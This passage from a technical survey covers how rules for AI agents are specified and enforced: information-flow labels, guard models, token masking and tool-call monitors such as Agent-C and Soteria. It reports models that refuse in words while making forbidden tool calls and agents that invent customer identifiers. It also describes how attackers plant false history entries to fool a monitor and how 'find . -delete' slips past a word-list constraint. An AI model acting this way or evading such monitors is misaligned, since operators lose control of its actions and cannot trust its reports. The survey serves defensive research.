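Timing can reveal a secret even when the program makes no free choices. Abate and colleagues consider a source language whose traces contain inputs and outputs, and a target language whose traces also contain the running time. Their trace relation pairs a source trace *s* with the target trace (*s*, *n*) for every running time *n*. Suppose two runs with different secrets have the same public output, but one takes 42 units of time and the other 43. The runs look the same at the source level, but anyone who can measure the running time can tell them apart at the target level.

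The compiler is correct under this relation, and its correctness preserves noninterference towards observers who cannot measure time. Abate and colleagues prove more generally that when the target shows strictly more than the source, secrecy at the source carries over only as secrecy towards observers with a suitably limited view. Similarly, a proof that an agent's tool calls reveal nothing about a customer would leave open whether their timing or the server log entries they create reveal something. A secrecy claim about tool calls has a definite meaning in the world only once someone has listed what outsiders can observe there.

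### Two kinds of rule for an agent

The rules "the agent never calls the export tool" and "the agent never reveals the customer's data" are different kinds of property, even though the second looks like a broader version of the first. The first is a safety property. One trace is enough to show a violation, a monitor can block the call, and an agent that does less than its specification allows still complies.

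The second, read as noninterference, is a hyperproperty. Agents are usually restricted by a list of permitted calls, which, like the one-bit example, is an abstract system with free choices. The delivery agent's list permits "morning" and "afternoon", and the language model chooses between them using everything in its context, which may include the customer's payment record. Proving that the agent makes only permitted calls does not establish what determines its choice between them.

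Checking the second rule takes at least two runs. Clarkson and Schneider show that if a fixed number of finite traces is enough to expose any violation, one can run that many copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary safety property of the combination. A team could give the agent the same delivery twice and change only the payment record. But language models usually sample their output at random, so two runs may differ even if the payment record has no effect, and the team would have to compare frequencies. Suppose the agent says "afternoon" to 50% of customers who pay on time and to 60% of the others. Both answers remain possible for both groups, so the version of noninterference above holds, yet over many deliveries the courier learns something about who pays on time.

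*Probabilistic noninterference* rules this out by requiring that the secret not change the probabilities of public outputs. *PACE* (2026), a defence that can weaken or block calls at the tool boundary, uses this property as a standard for comparison but does not claim to satisfy it. Methods that compare pairs of runs need an adequate model of both runs, and a tool's code does not determine which inputs the agent will give it.

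Taken literally, noninterference is also too strict for most work. The courier, for example, needs the customer's address. A usable rule has to specify which information may go to whom, and under what conditions.

### Tracking labels instead

The usual substitute is *information-flow control*, which attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to anything computed from that data, and checks labels before each tool call. A simple scheme has two labels, public and secret, and anything computed from a secret is secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a richer scheme, in which a label is the set of people who may read the data. When two pieces of data are combined, the result gets the intersection of their labels, because only someone allowed to read both may read the result. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security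 and Autonomy* (2026) states the matching policy that a tool call may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Labelling data with the people allowed to receive it turns a question about many runs into one about a single run. "No call sends data to a person outside its label" is a safety property of labelled traces, so a monitor can enforce it by blocking calls. Proving noninterference also requires showing that the labels capture every way the secret can influence the output.

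The drawback is that labels record possible influence, whether or not any occurred. Nobody can yet tell which parts of a language model's context affected its answer, so the output has to carry the labels of everything that went in (*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, 2025). Once the delivery agent has read a payment record that only employees may see, the monitor blocks every later message to the courier, even one that gives a slot from the courier's own calendar. In a long session, most data ends up with the most restrictive label, so the labels stop being useful.

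CaMeL (2025) and FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, reduce the problem by limiting what the main model reads. Both use Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern. One model plans and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. A second model, which has no tools, reads that data and only returns values. In CaMeL, the first model writes a program, and an interpreter runs it and tracks the labels. The pattern's first purpose is to stop *prompt injection*, in which an agent obeys instructions planted in the data it reads, but the same labels can also protect secrets.

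FIDES stores a tool result in a variable when reading it would change the label of the model's context. The delivery agent could then pass the payment record to the accounts department without reading it, and still write to the courier. This works only if the right sequence of calls does not depend on the hidden contents. If the agent needs the customer's preferred slot from the same record, the second model can extract it in a fixed format. FIDES has an option to release values drawn from small sets because they can carry little information, such as at most one bit for a choice between "morning" and "afternoon". But the option cannot distinguish a preferred slot from a payment status in the same format, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) criticizes it for this reason. The option was switched off in FIDES's own evaluation.

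Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents with tools. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the attacks. With policies enforced, it completed more tasks than a basic agent using the same 2024 model: 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. Its formal guarantee for secrets is weaker than noninterference because it covers *explicit* flows, in which secret data ends up in what the agent sends, but not cases where a secret only influences which step comes next.

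Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL. Its tracking misses some dependencies from conditional branches, and its interpreter runs inside a retry loop that the tracking does not cover, so a guarantee for one attempt would not extend to the whole run. Their alternative is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. A machine-checked proof establishes probabilistic noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during the run. The proof does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a run finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score, so the overblocking is at least partly due to CaMeL's design.

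Other recent systems relax the separation between the two models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model that has read untrusted data keep calling tools, as long as a running label summarizing everything it has read permits each call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source, which would block less but give up a yes-or-no guarantee.

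The choice of policy matters as much as the tracking. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell with information-flow control for agents, describes a policy that lets data go to unauthorized readers if no untrusted data influenced the decision to send it. This lets users share their own files and still stops injected instructions. This policy would also have let the slide deck go to the consultant, because a trusted employee asked for the email. The strict policy would have blocked the email if the monitor had looked up the group's members.

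## Rules about what the model writes

The text an agent generates is the earliest place to apply a rule, because no tool call has run yet. Every language model produces text, so one monitor can serve a chatbot, a coding agent and an email agent. Some harms also consist of the text itself. If an employee asks the company's agent what a colleague earns and the agent answers, the harm is done once the employee reads the reply. No mailbox or database changes, and the agent may have looked up the salary earlier for a legitimate reason. A text monitor can prevent this only if the application holds the reply back until the check finishes. If the reply appears word by word, the employee may see the salary before then.

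A program can check a rule about form, such as "Write every date as YYYY-MM-DD", from the characters alone, but a model can break a rule about meaning, such as "Never reveal a colleague's salary", in countless wordings.

### Rules about meaning

Companies usually check rules about meaning with a guard model. *LPG* (2026) describes the standard kind as a lightweight classifier that screens prompts and responses against a list of risk categories. Many of these classifiers output only a label, and *ConsisGuard* (2026) points out that a label gives little evidence of how the classifier reached it. The specification therefore consists of the list of categories and whatever the classifier learned from its training examples. If no category covers salaries, the company has to retrain the classifier to add a rule about them.

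Newer guard models take a written policy as input along with the conversation, so the company can change a rule by editing a sentence. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such models, requires them to identify every rule in the policy that a conversation violates. The policy text is the specification, and the guard model is a fallible monitor for it. Some guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict, and ConsisGuard proposes evaluating both whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. The framing of a task can also mislead a model acting as a judge.

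Better guard models will make fewer mistakes, but for some rules no program can avoid mistakes entirely. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite text. They prove that a perfect guard, which blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one, exists exactly when the rule is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can determine whether any given text breaks it. Such an algorithm is itself a perfect guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, it can be used to decide the rule. Given any text, an algorithm can search through the model's prompts and random choices until some combination produces that text, then check whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every text.

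A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but the rule "Never write a program that deletes a file when run" is not, because an algorithm that checked it would also solve the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm can do this for all programs. Any guard that catches every violation of the rule must therefore also block infinitely many harmless texts. The error rate in ordinary use does not follow from this result and may be very low. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, though perhaps not one that runs in a reasonable time.

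Amer and colleagues recommend stating such a rule as a tolerated error rate for a specified use and a specified attacker. If the rule must hold exactly, they favour enforcing it on actions. A monitor that can see and stop every action of a running program only has to recognize a deletion when the program attempts it.

Under the salary rule, whether the employee may know a colleague's salary depends on whether she is his manager, which the conversation may not mention. As with the group email, the same reply can be a violation or not, so the guard model would have to look up whether she manages him.

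### Rules about form

Software can enforce rules about form while the model writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, which is called *masking*, and then picks the next token from the rest. The strict mode for tool calls described earlier works this way.

Masking requires judging unfinished text. Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, call a constraint Φ *prefix-closed* if

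for every text *s* that satisfies Φ, every prefix of *s* also satisfies Φ.

As with any safety property, once the text breaks the rule, nothing the model adds can make it comply. The rule "the text never contains the command rm" (which deletes files) is prefix-closed, meaning that every prefix of a compliant text also complies. "The text is a date in the form YYYY-MM-DD" is not, because "2024-10-15" satisfies it and its prefix "2024" does not. We can fix this by requiring that the text can still be completed to a valid date. Software can enforce the revised rule token by token, as long as it also stops the model from ending the text early, for example at "2024-10".

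BEAVER uses prefix-closed constraints for a different purpose, which is to calculate how likely a model is to comply without any masking. For a given prompt, the exact answer is the total probability of all compliant replies, but there are far too many replies to list. The program therefore builds a tree of partial replies. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished one, runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token, and adds the continuations to the tree. If a continuation already violates the constraint, the program discards it along with everything that could follow. At any point,

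lower bound = total probability of the finished replies known to comply,

upper bound = lower bound + total probability of everything still unresolved.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a command that lists all files in a directory. The constraint forbids rm, chmod (which changes permissions) and the path of the system's password file. In the first run of the model, the most probable first token is ls, at 0.60. The forbidden tokens rm and chmod have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.05, and the rest is divided between echo (0.15), cat (0.05) and an empty reply (0.03). Discarding rm and chmod lowers the upper bound on the probability of compliance from 1 to 0.83. Four more runs yield three complete, compliant commands with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, so the lower bound is 0.58. The unresolved 0.25 includes the 0.05 for cat, which displays files and might go on to name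 the password file. The probability that the model complies is therefore certain to lie between 0.58 and 0.83, whereas a sample of replies would give only an estimate.

Suresh and colleagues tested BEAVER on mathematics problems, leaks of private email addresses and insecure code. With the same amount of computation, its bounds were 6 to 8 times tighter than bounds from sampling whole replies, and it identified 3 to 4 times as many high-risk cases.

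Each result applies to one prompt, and only to the constraint as written. A model could satisfy the constraint with certainty and still empty the directory, because on a real computer the command "find . -delete" removes files without using any of the forbidden words.

### Enforcing a rule about calls on the tokens

A tool call is text until the parser extracts it, so masking can also enforce rules about calls. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that follow written procedures, such as a company's manual for booking business trips. Language models translate the manual into constraints on the arguments of calls and into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. The system uses these to work out, at each point in a run, which calls would break the manual's rules, either immediately or unavoidably later, and which would advance the task.

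MENTOR's *token shield* applies the result during generation. Suppose the manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 km. Before the check, the shield masks the tokens that lead only to `book_flight` or `book_train` and raises the probability of those that lead to `check_distance`. If the distance is 300 km, only the flight is forbidden, so the shield has to allow the shared prefix `book_` and mask the token that would commit the model to a flight.

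Masking alone does not guarantee compliance, because the shield constrains each argument separately. In the slide-deck example, an email may have a confidential attachment or an outside recipient but not both, and a mask applied to one argument at a time can let the combination through. Anand and colleagues therefore check each finished call again before it runs.

They compared the token shield with a *prompt shield*, which blocks forbidden calls and tells the agent in words what to do instead. A task counted as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five runs. On the banking tasks of AgentOrca, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow procedures, the open model Llama 3.1 passed 0% of tasks without a shield, 43% with the token shield and 76% with the prompt shield. On the MANTRA benchmark, the same model sometimes failed to act on the written advice. The token shield raised its score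 there from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%, depending on the domain.

The token shield needs access to the model's token probabilities, and Anand and colleagues tested it only on open models. Developers have to adapt it to each model's tool-call format. The guarantee also depends on the translation of the manual, which nobody has proved correct.

### Refusals and forbidden calls in the same run

MENTOR checks an agent's tool calls but not its text. Most safety tests check only the text, measuring whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Mind the GAP* measured both text and tool calls in the same runs in February 2026. It tested six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5) in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each domain had seven scenarios with a forbidden request, most of them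 using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training), and two with a legitimate request.

Every scenario ran under three system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The neutral prompt contained an instruction to use the tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced prompt added an instruction to verify authorization before any call, and the tool-encouraging prompt added one to call the relevant tools before replying. With variations in wording and monitoring, and three repetitions, there were 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of which involved forbidden requests.

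The benchmark's central measure, also called GAP, counts a run if

the final reply refuses and contains none of the planted personal data, and the run includes at least one forbidden call.

Under the safety-reinforced prompt, 219 of the roughly 4,500 runs with a forbidden request (about 5%) met this definition, including some from each of the six models. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs, and 211 of these (79.3%) contained a forbidden call. That share was 7.2% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. In some of GPT-5.2's runs, the reply had placeholders in place of sensitive data, but the arguments of its calls contained the real values.

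The benchmark scores only the final reply, after all calls have finished, so these figures do not show that the models refused and then acted anyway. A model that queried patient records, recognized the problem and declined to share them counts the same as one that exported the records and then claimed to have refused. The query may still be a violation, since in a real deployment it would have reached the database, but it is less serious than exporting the records.

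The tools were also mock-ups that returned all their data for any query, with no login or permission checks. In four of the six domains, any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden. Refusals were identified by matching text patterns, which agreed with a language-model judge in 97.1% of the cases compared. Nearly all the disagreements were refusals that the patterns missed, which probably made the GAP figures too low.

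Much of the difference between the models came from how readily they used tools. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others, but it made no calls at all in 74% of runs. When they made at least one call, all six models made no forbidden call in 11% to 24% of runs.

In some runs, a monitor blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. The monitor did not detectably change how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. Under the neutral prompt, it reduced the share of runs in which the reply contained personal data from a forbidden call by 6 to 31 percentage points. Controls on the tools therefore prevented some of the harm in the text.

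### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) compares separate runs of the same request. Its 2,304 prompts form matched triples: a chat version without tools, a version with tools and normal wording, and a version with tools and wording that pressures the model. Half the triples are harmful requests. For each of five open models, the paper calculates how many of the harmful requests the model refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools.

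| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of these, unsafe call under normal wording | Of these, unsafe call under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its tool calls. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely as Llama's to turn into unsafe calls. Command-R's figure was again low because it rarely used tools. It made calls on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. All five models are small or older open models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current frontier systems. The experiment also recorded the calls without running them.

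In the versions with tools, the request named specific tools, so its wording changed too. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the tools from that of the wording by keeping the request fixed and changing the setting step by step for eight open models. A system prompt that encouraged tool use, with no tools available, made little difference. Making the tools visible lowered every model's refusal rate, even with an instruction to answer in words, and an instruction to make the call lowered it further. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94% in chat to 40% with visible tools and 10% with the instruction to act. Across the eight models, the total drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The exact size of these drops is uncertain because the scoring changed too. A classifier judged the chat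 replies, while the runs with tools were scored by whether the model called the relevant function.

Both teams looked for a cause inside the models. Gupta and colleagues recorded the activations just before the first token of the reply and averaged them separately over harmful and harmless chat prompts. They used the difference between the two averages to define a direction, and the *refusal signal* is how far a prompt's activations extend along it. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were present. A weak signal also predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86, where guessing would score 0.5. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one.

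Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the model then made no call at all. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. When Gupta and colleagues strengthened the signal further in Mistral and Llama, the setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones. The signal seems to influence whether a model acts more than which action it chooses, so it is more useful for monitoring than for control.

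Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' activations encoded a request's harmfulness about as well with tools present as without them. With tools, however, the models refused only at a higher level of encoded harm.

### Why this is not a failure of refinement

Safety in text fails to carry over to tool calls for a different reason from the one that can stop a call-level rule from carrying over to the world. Refinement compares two descriptions of the same behaviour, but a refusal and a call are separate parts of the agent's output. The output of a run can be written as a pair (*m*, *c*), where *m* is the message to the user and *c* is the list of calls. A rule about messages restricts *m* but allows any *c*, so it guarantees nothing about calls. The message "I can't share patient records" satisfies such a rule whether the agent makes no calls or makes one that exports the records.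 The experiments show that models produce pairs in which the calls contradict the message, and that some models do so often.

The parser turns the tokens of a tool call into a definite function name and arguments. A monitor that reads all the generated text, and parses it as the application does, can therefore check rules about them exactly. "Text-level safety" can refer to this kind of monitoring or to monitoring only the messages, which cannot check or constrain the agent's tool calls.

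A company could write a rule that links the model's final reply to its tool calls, such as "if the final reply refuses, the run contains no forbidden call". This is a trace property of messages and calls together, and every run that Mind the GAP counts breaks it. But the final reply comes after the calls, so a monitor for this rule would report the violation too late to prevent it. To prevent a forbidden call, the company needs a rule that applies to the call itself, whatever the model tells the user.

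## Rules about tool calls and their order

A call monitor runs between the parser and the application's code. For each proposed call, it evaluates a predicate on the function name, the arguments and any history it keeps. It can then allow the call, deny it and return the reason to the model, or repair it, for example by making the model generate a different one.

The simplest rules apply to a single call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives some typical examples: refuse transfers above a certain amount, limit the agent to a list of tools chosen for the task, or ask the user before any deletion. AgentSpec and Progent, two systems from 2025, let developers write rules like these in small dedicated languages. An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, some predicates and an enforcement action. For the slide deck, the trigger could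 be any email call, the predicates could check that the attachment is confidential and the recipient is outside the company, and the action could be to deny the call. Some rule engines also keep state, so a developer can add custom code that checks earlier calls. Kekatos and colleagues object that every application then needs its own code, which is hard to audit or reuse.

### Harm spread over several calls

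If every call in a harmful run also occurs in some harmless run that the company wants to permit, a monitor that judges each call in isolation has to allow all of those calls, and therefore the harmful run. In Yu, Carroll and Bentley's simulated bank, for example, only a rule about the running total can catch the second half of a split payment.

Earlier tool calls can also matter because they show where an argument came from. Kekatos and colleagues compare two runs in which an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The two transfers look equally ordinary, but the agent read different things before making them. In the harmless run, the inbox contains an invoice from a supplier whose account number also appears in the past transactions. In the other, the account number appears only in an email that an attacker planted.

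### A rule about order

Rules about order let the predicate refer to earlier calls. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use airline bookings as an example. One of their rules is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after it has looked up the same reservation. In symbols,

∀*c*₁ : Cancel(*x*). ∃*c*₂ : Lookup(*x*′). *c*₂ ≺ *c*₁ ∧ *x* = *x*′,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are calls in the trace, *x* and *x*′ are the reservation numbers in their arguments, and ≺ means "happens before". The condition *x* = *x*′ stops the agent from looking up one reservation and cancelling another. The rule is a safety property, because a lookup after the cancellation cannot repair the violation, so a monitor can enforce it by blocking calls.

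Soteria's monitor keeps a list of completed calls with their arguments and results. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor adds it to the end of the list with the result blank and evaluates every rule that could forbid the call. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has looked up a reservation and proposes to cancel it, but a rule also requires a check that the passenger has not already flown any of the flights. The monitor blocks the cancellation and identifies the missing check. After the agent makes the check and proposes the cancellation again, the monitor allows it. Once the tool has run, the monitor fills in the result and evaluates any rules that depend on it.

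An agent could look up a reservation, learn that it is not eligible for cancellation, and cancel it anyway, so Soteria also has rules about the results of tool calls. For a cancellation, the check for flown flights must have returned "true", and at least one of these conditions must hold: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled a flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance. Rules can also restrict the flow of data. For example, a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the model cannot make it up.

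### From one compliant call to a compliant run

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) that their monitor, Agent-C, keeps a run compliant from one call to the next. One of its rules for an online shop lets the agent read an order's details only if an earlier search by email address found a customer and that customer owns the order. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C looks this up in the shop's database through read-only functions, much as LEANGUARD takes facts from a snapshot. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data in the meantime.

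Agent-C counts an unfinished trace τ as compliant with a set of rules Ψ, written τ ⊢ Ψ, if at least one way of continuing τ to the end satisfies Ψ. The guarantee is

if τ ⊢ Ψ and Agent-C allows the call *e*, then τ*e* ⊢ Ψ,

where τ*e* is the trace τ followed by *e*. The argument goes as follows:

1. The empty trace is compliant, provided that the rules do not contradict one another.
2. When the model proposes *e*, Agent-C translates τ*e* and Ψ into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for ways to make formulas true, looks for a continuation of τ*e* that satisfies Ψ.
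3. If the solver finds that one exists, τ*e* is compliant by definition, and Agent-C passes *e* to the tool.
4. Otherwise Agent-C discards *e* and has the model try again. After a fixed number of failures it records an error message instead of a call. No rule mentions these messages, so the trace stays compliant.
5. The tool's output joins the trace. It cannot turn the call that produced it into a violation, because a rule about a call may refer only to the outputs of earlier calls.

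Repeating steps 2 to 5 extends the guarantee to the whole run. The guarantee does not depend on the model, so it also holds when an attacker controls what the model proposes. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call, which may block a harmless call but does not let a forbidden one through. The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the checked calls, a limit it shares with Moon and Varshney's verified agent framework.

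With open models, Agent-C intervenes during generation, as MENTOR does, and goes back to the start of the function name when a call fails the check. Closed models do not provide the token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C prompts them again instead. Kamath and colleagues tested both versions on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The table gives the results for two closed models.

| Model and domain | Runs without a violation, before → with Agent-C | Tasks completed without a violation, before → with Agent-C |
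|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated user tried to get the agent to do something forbidden, such as cancelling another customer's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal in 29.4% of these runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

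The comparison with AgentSpec used smaller open models. With Qwen3-32B, 84.1% of AgentSpec's ordinary retail runs had no violations. AgentSpec completed 37.4% of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 53.3% for Agent-C. On airline tasks, AgentSpec completed slightly more, 38.7% against 35.8%. Agent-C's compliance scores were perfect, as expected from the proof. They confirm that the program enforces the rules as written but do not test whether those rules match the shop's policy.

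### What the history has to contain

A rule about earlier events is only as good as the record of them. Kekatos and colleagues studied this by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitoring program. They wrote their rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular objects, such as a payee, and to lengths of time. Five general rules each require an approval before a certain type of risky action. The rule for destructive actions is

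□ ∀*a*. (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*)),

where □ again means "at every step" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The paper calls these rules obligations, although each requires an approval beforehand rather than an action afterwards.

On recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules fired in 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%). The false alarms come more from the benchmark's format than from the logic. The user in AgentDojo writes only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve an action the agent proposes. A rule against risky actions without approval therefore prohibits every risky action, including an ordinary bank transfer. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything. The false-alarm rate might be much lower on such data, but Kekatos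 and colleagues did not measure it.

A more precise rule uses data that AgentDojo does record and fires only on transfers to a payee who has not appeared in earlier account data. In the banking tasks, it raised false alarms in 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 44.0% for a rule that fires on every unapproved transfer. It also detected fewer successful attacks, 70.0% instead of 79.2%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across all the models in the AgentDojo data, the narrower rule raised 75 fewer false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs.

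Attackers can also write into the history. When Kekatos and colleagues planted a line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account, the monitor accepted the payee as known in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if a lookup by the agent itself had returned the name. The planted lines then had no effect, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the rule.

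Checking a time limit requires timestamps, which none of the three attack benchmarks in the study records, so the paper demonstrates such rules on logs written for the purpose. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, MonPoly accepts a data export made 12 hours after consent and reports a violation for one made 48 hours after. This shows that the logic can express the rule, but not how often the rule would be triggered in practice.

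### Duties to act

An agent can violate a safety rule by not making a call. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an *obligation* as a safety-critical action that is required but not yet performed. For example, an agent may use a secret key legitimately but then fail to remove a copy that others can read.

A list of forbidden calls cannot express the duty to remove the key. Deleting calls from a trace that complies with such a list never makes it violate the list, but deleting the call that removes the key makes a compliant trace violate the duty.

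Temporal logic can express the duty. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use the pattern

G(*trigger* → F *response*),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". With the trigger "the agent uses the key" and the response "the agent removes the key", every use must lead to a removal. As with the rule about confirming to the employee, an unfinished session can always still comply. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep the rule "active" until the session ends, and only then can it count as failed.

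Agent-C's guarantee is weak here for the same reason. Its language can require a follow-up call, but a trace that lacks one can still be continued in a compliant way, so the check before each call finds no violation. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C checks whether stopping there would violate a rule and, if so, marks the ending as an error.

A monitor can enforce more rules if the application lets it refuse the agent's attempt to finish. "The agent does not finish while the key is still in place" is then a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it by sending the agent back to work. The key can still be left in place if the program crashes or the agent reaches its turn limit. In Soteria, a program verifies a written plan before the first tool call. If a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, every path through the plan that ends in success must include that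 step. The model can depart from the plan, so Soteria checks again at the end.

All these methods require someone to have written the duty down. Feng and colleagues tested whether guard models can work out the duties themselves from a task and its trajectory. They first measured how often agents leave obligations unfulfilled on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests the security of code written by agents. Among GLM-5.3's runs that passed the functional tests, 56.92% left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. A language model assigned the labels, and a run could receive both.

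Some failures could fit either category. One agent added a "remember me" login to a web application without making the server reject expired sessions. Feng and colleagues count the missing check as an unfulfilled obligation, but a reviewer could also call the login code a forbidden insecure change. The number of failures in each category is therefore less certain than the overall failure rate on the safety tests, which was 80.77% of runs for GLM-5.3.

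The paper's benchmark contains 240 trajectories, half of them with unfulfilled obligations. Two software engineers checked the labels. Of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the largest share of the obligations, 48.97%, and no model gave exactly the right set in more than 10.00% of cases. A guard model trained for the task on 40,000 synthetic examples found 57.52% of the obligations and gave exactly the right set in 21.67% of cases. These results are for coding and terminal work, where the obligations depend on details of the software. A company's rule to log out after each session would be much easier to write and check.

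### Blocked calls and safe runs

An agent whose call is blocked still has a task to finish. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens next in 2,970 τ-bench runs covering 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. The runs used two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the first, the model's calls ran immediately. In the second, the same model also planned each step and acted as a verifier that could reject a proposed action. The third added the benchmark's policy to the verifier's instructions. After three rejections in one turn, the system carried out the last proposal anyway.

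With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. Yet in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and arrangement, fewer than 5% of runs completed the task without a violation, and in the twelfth, 5.3% did.

| Model and domain | Completed: no verifier → verifier with policy | Completed without a violation: no verifier → verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|
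| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

The two kinds of figure count different things. Interception is a share of proposals, while a run is safe only if it contains no violation at all. Suppose an agent proposes a forbidden cancellation 17 times and the verifier blocks the first 16. The interception rate is 94.1%, and the reservation is still gone. (The paper's introduction and conclusion describe the 94% as a share of episodes, but the section that defines it counts proposals.)

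The difference in counting is not enough to explain results this close to zero. If the verifier caught each non-compliant proposal independently with a probability of 94.1%, a run with ten such proposals would still have a 54% chance of having no violations. The rule that let the last proposal through after three rejections also explains little, because it took effect in only 28 runs.

A more important cause seems to be that the verifier was poorly suited to catching one type of violation. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, the agent used made-up data or an identifier it had not obtained from the system. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test environment accepted this as a real customer. The verifier's printed instructions tell it to approve every search for a user's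 identity, so it would probably have allowed this call too. Sah and colleagues instead propose a rule based on the run's history, in which a program rejects any identifier that did not appear in earlier tool results.

The paper also attributes the low scores to agents that cannot recover from a rejection, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the two arrangements with a verifier, agents completed the task in 21.3% of runs without rejections or tool errors, 18.7% of runs with rejections but no tool errors, and 7.7% of runs with both. These figures include unsafe completions. The extra checking also multiplied tokens per run by 2.0 to 2.8, the "tax" in the paper's title.

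Both models are small, and each had to verify its own proposals. Even without a verifier, they completed at most 28.7% of tasks, so the share of safe completions could not have been high. Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in the literature they surveyed, but warn that it rests on a single study and needs independent replication.

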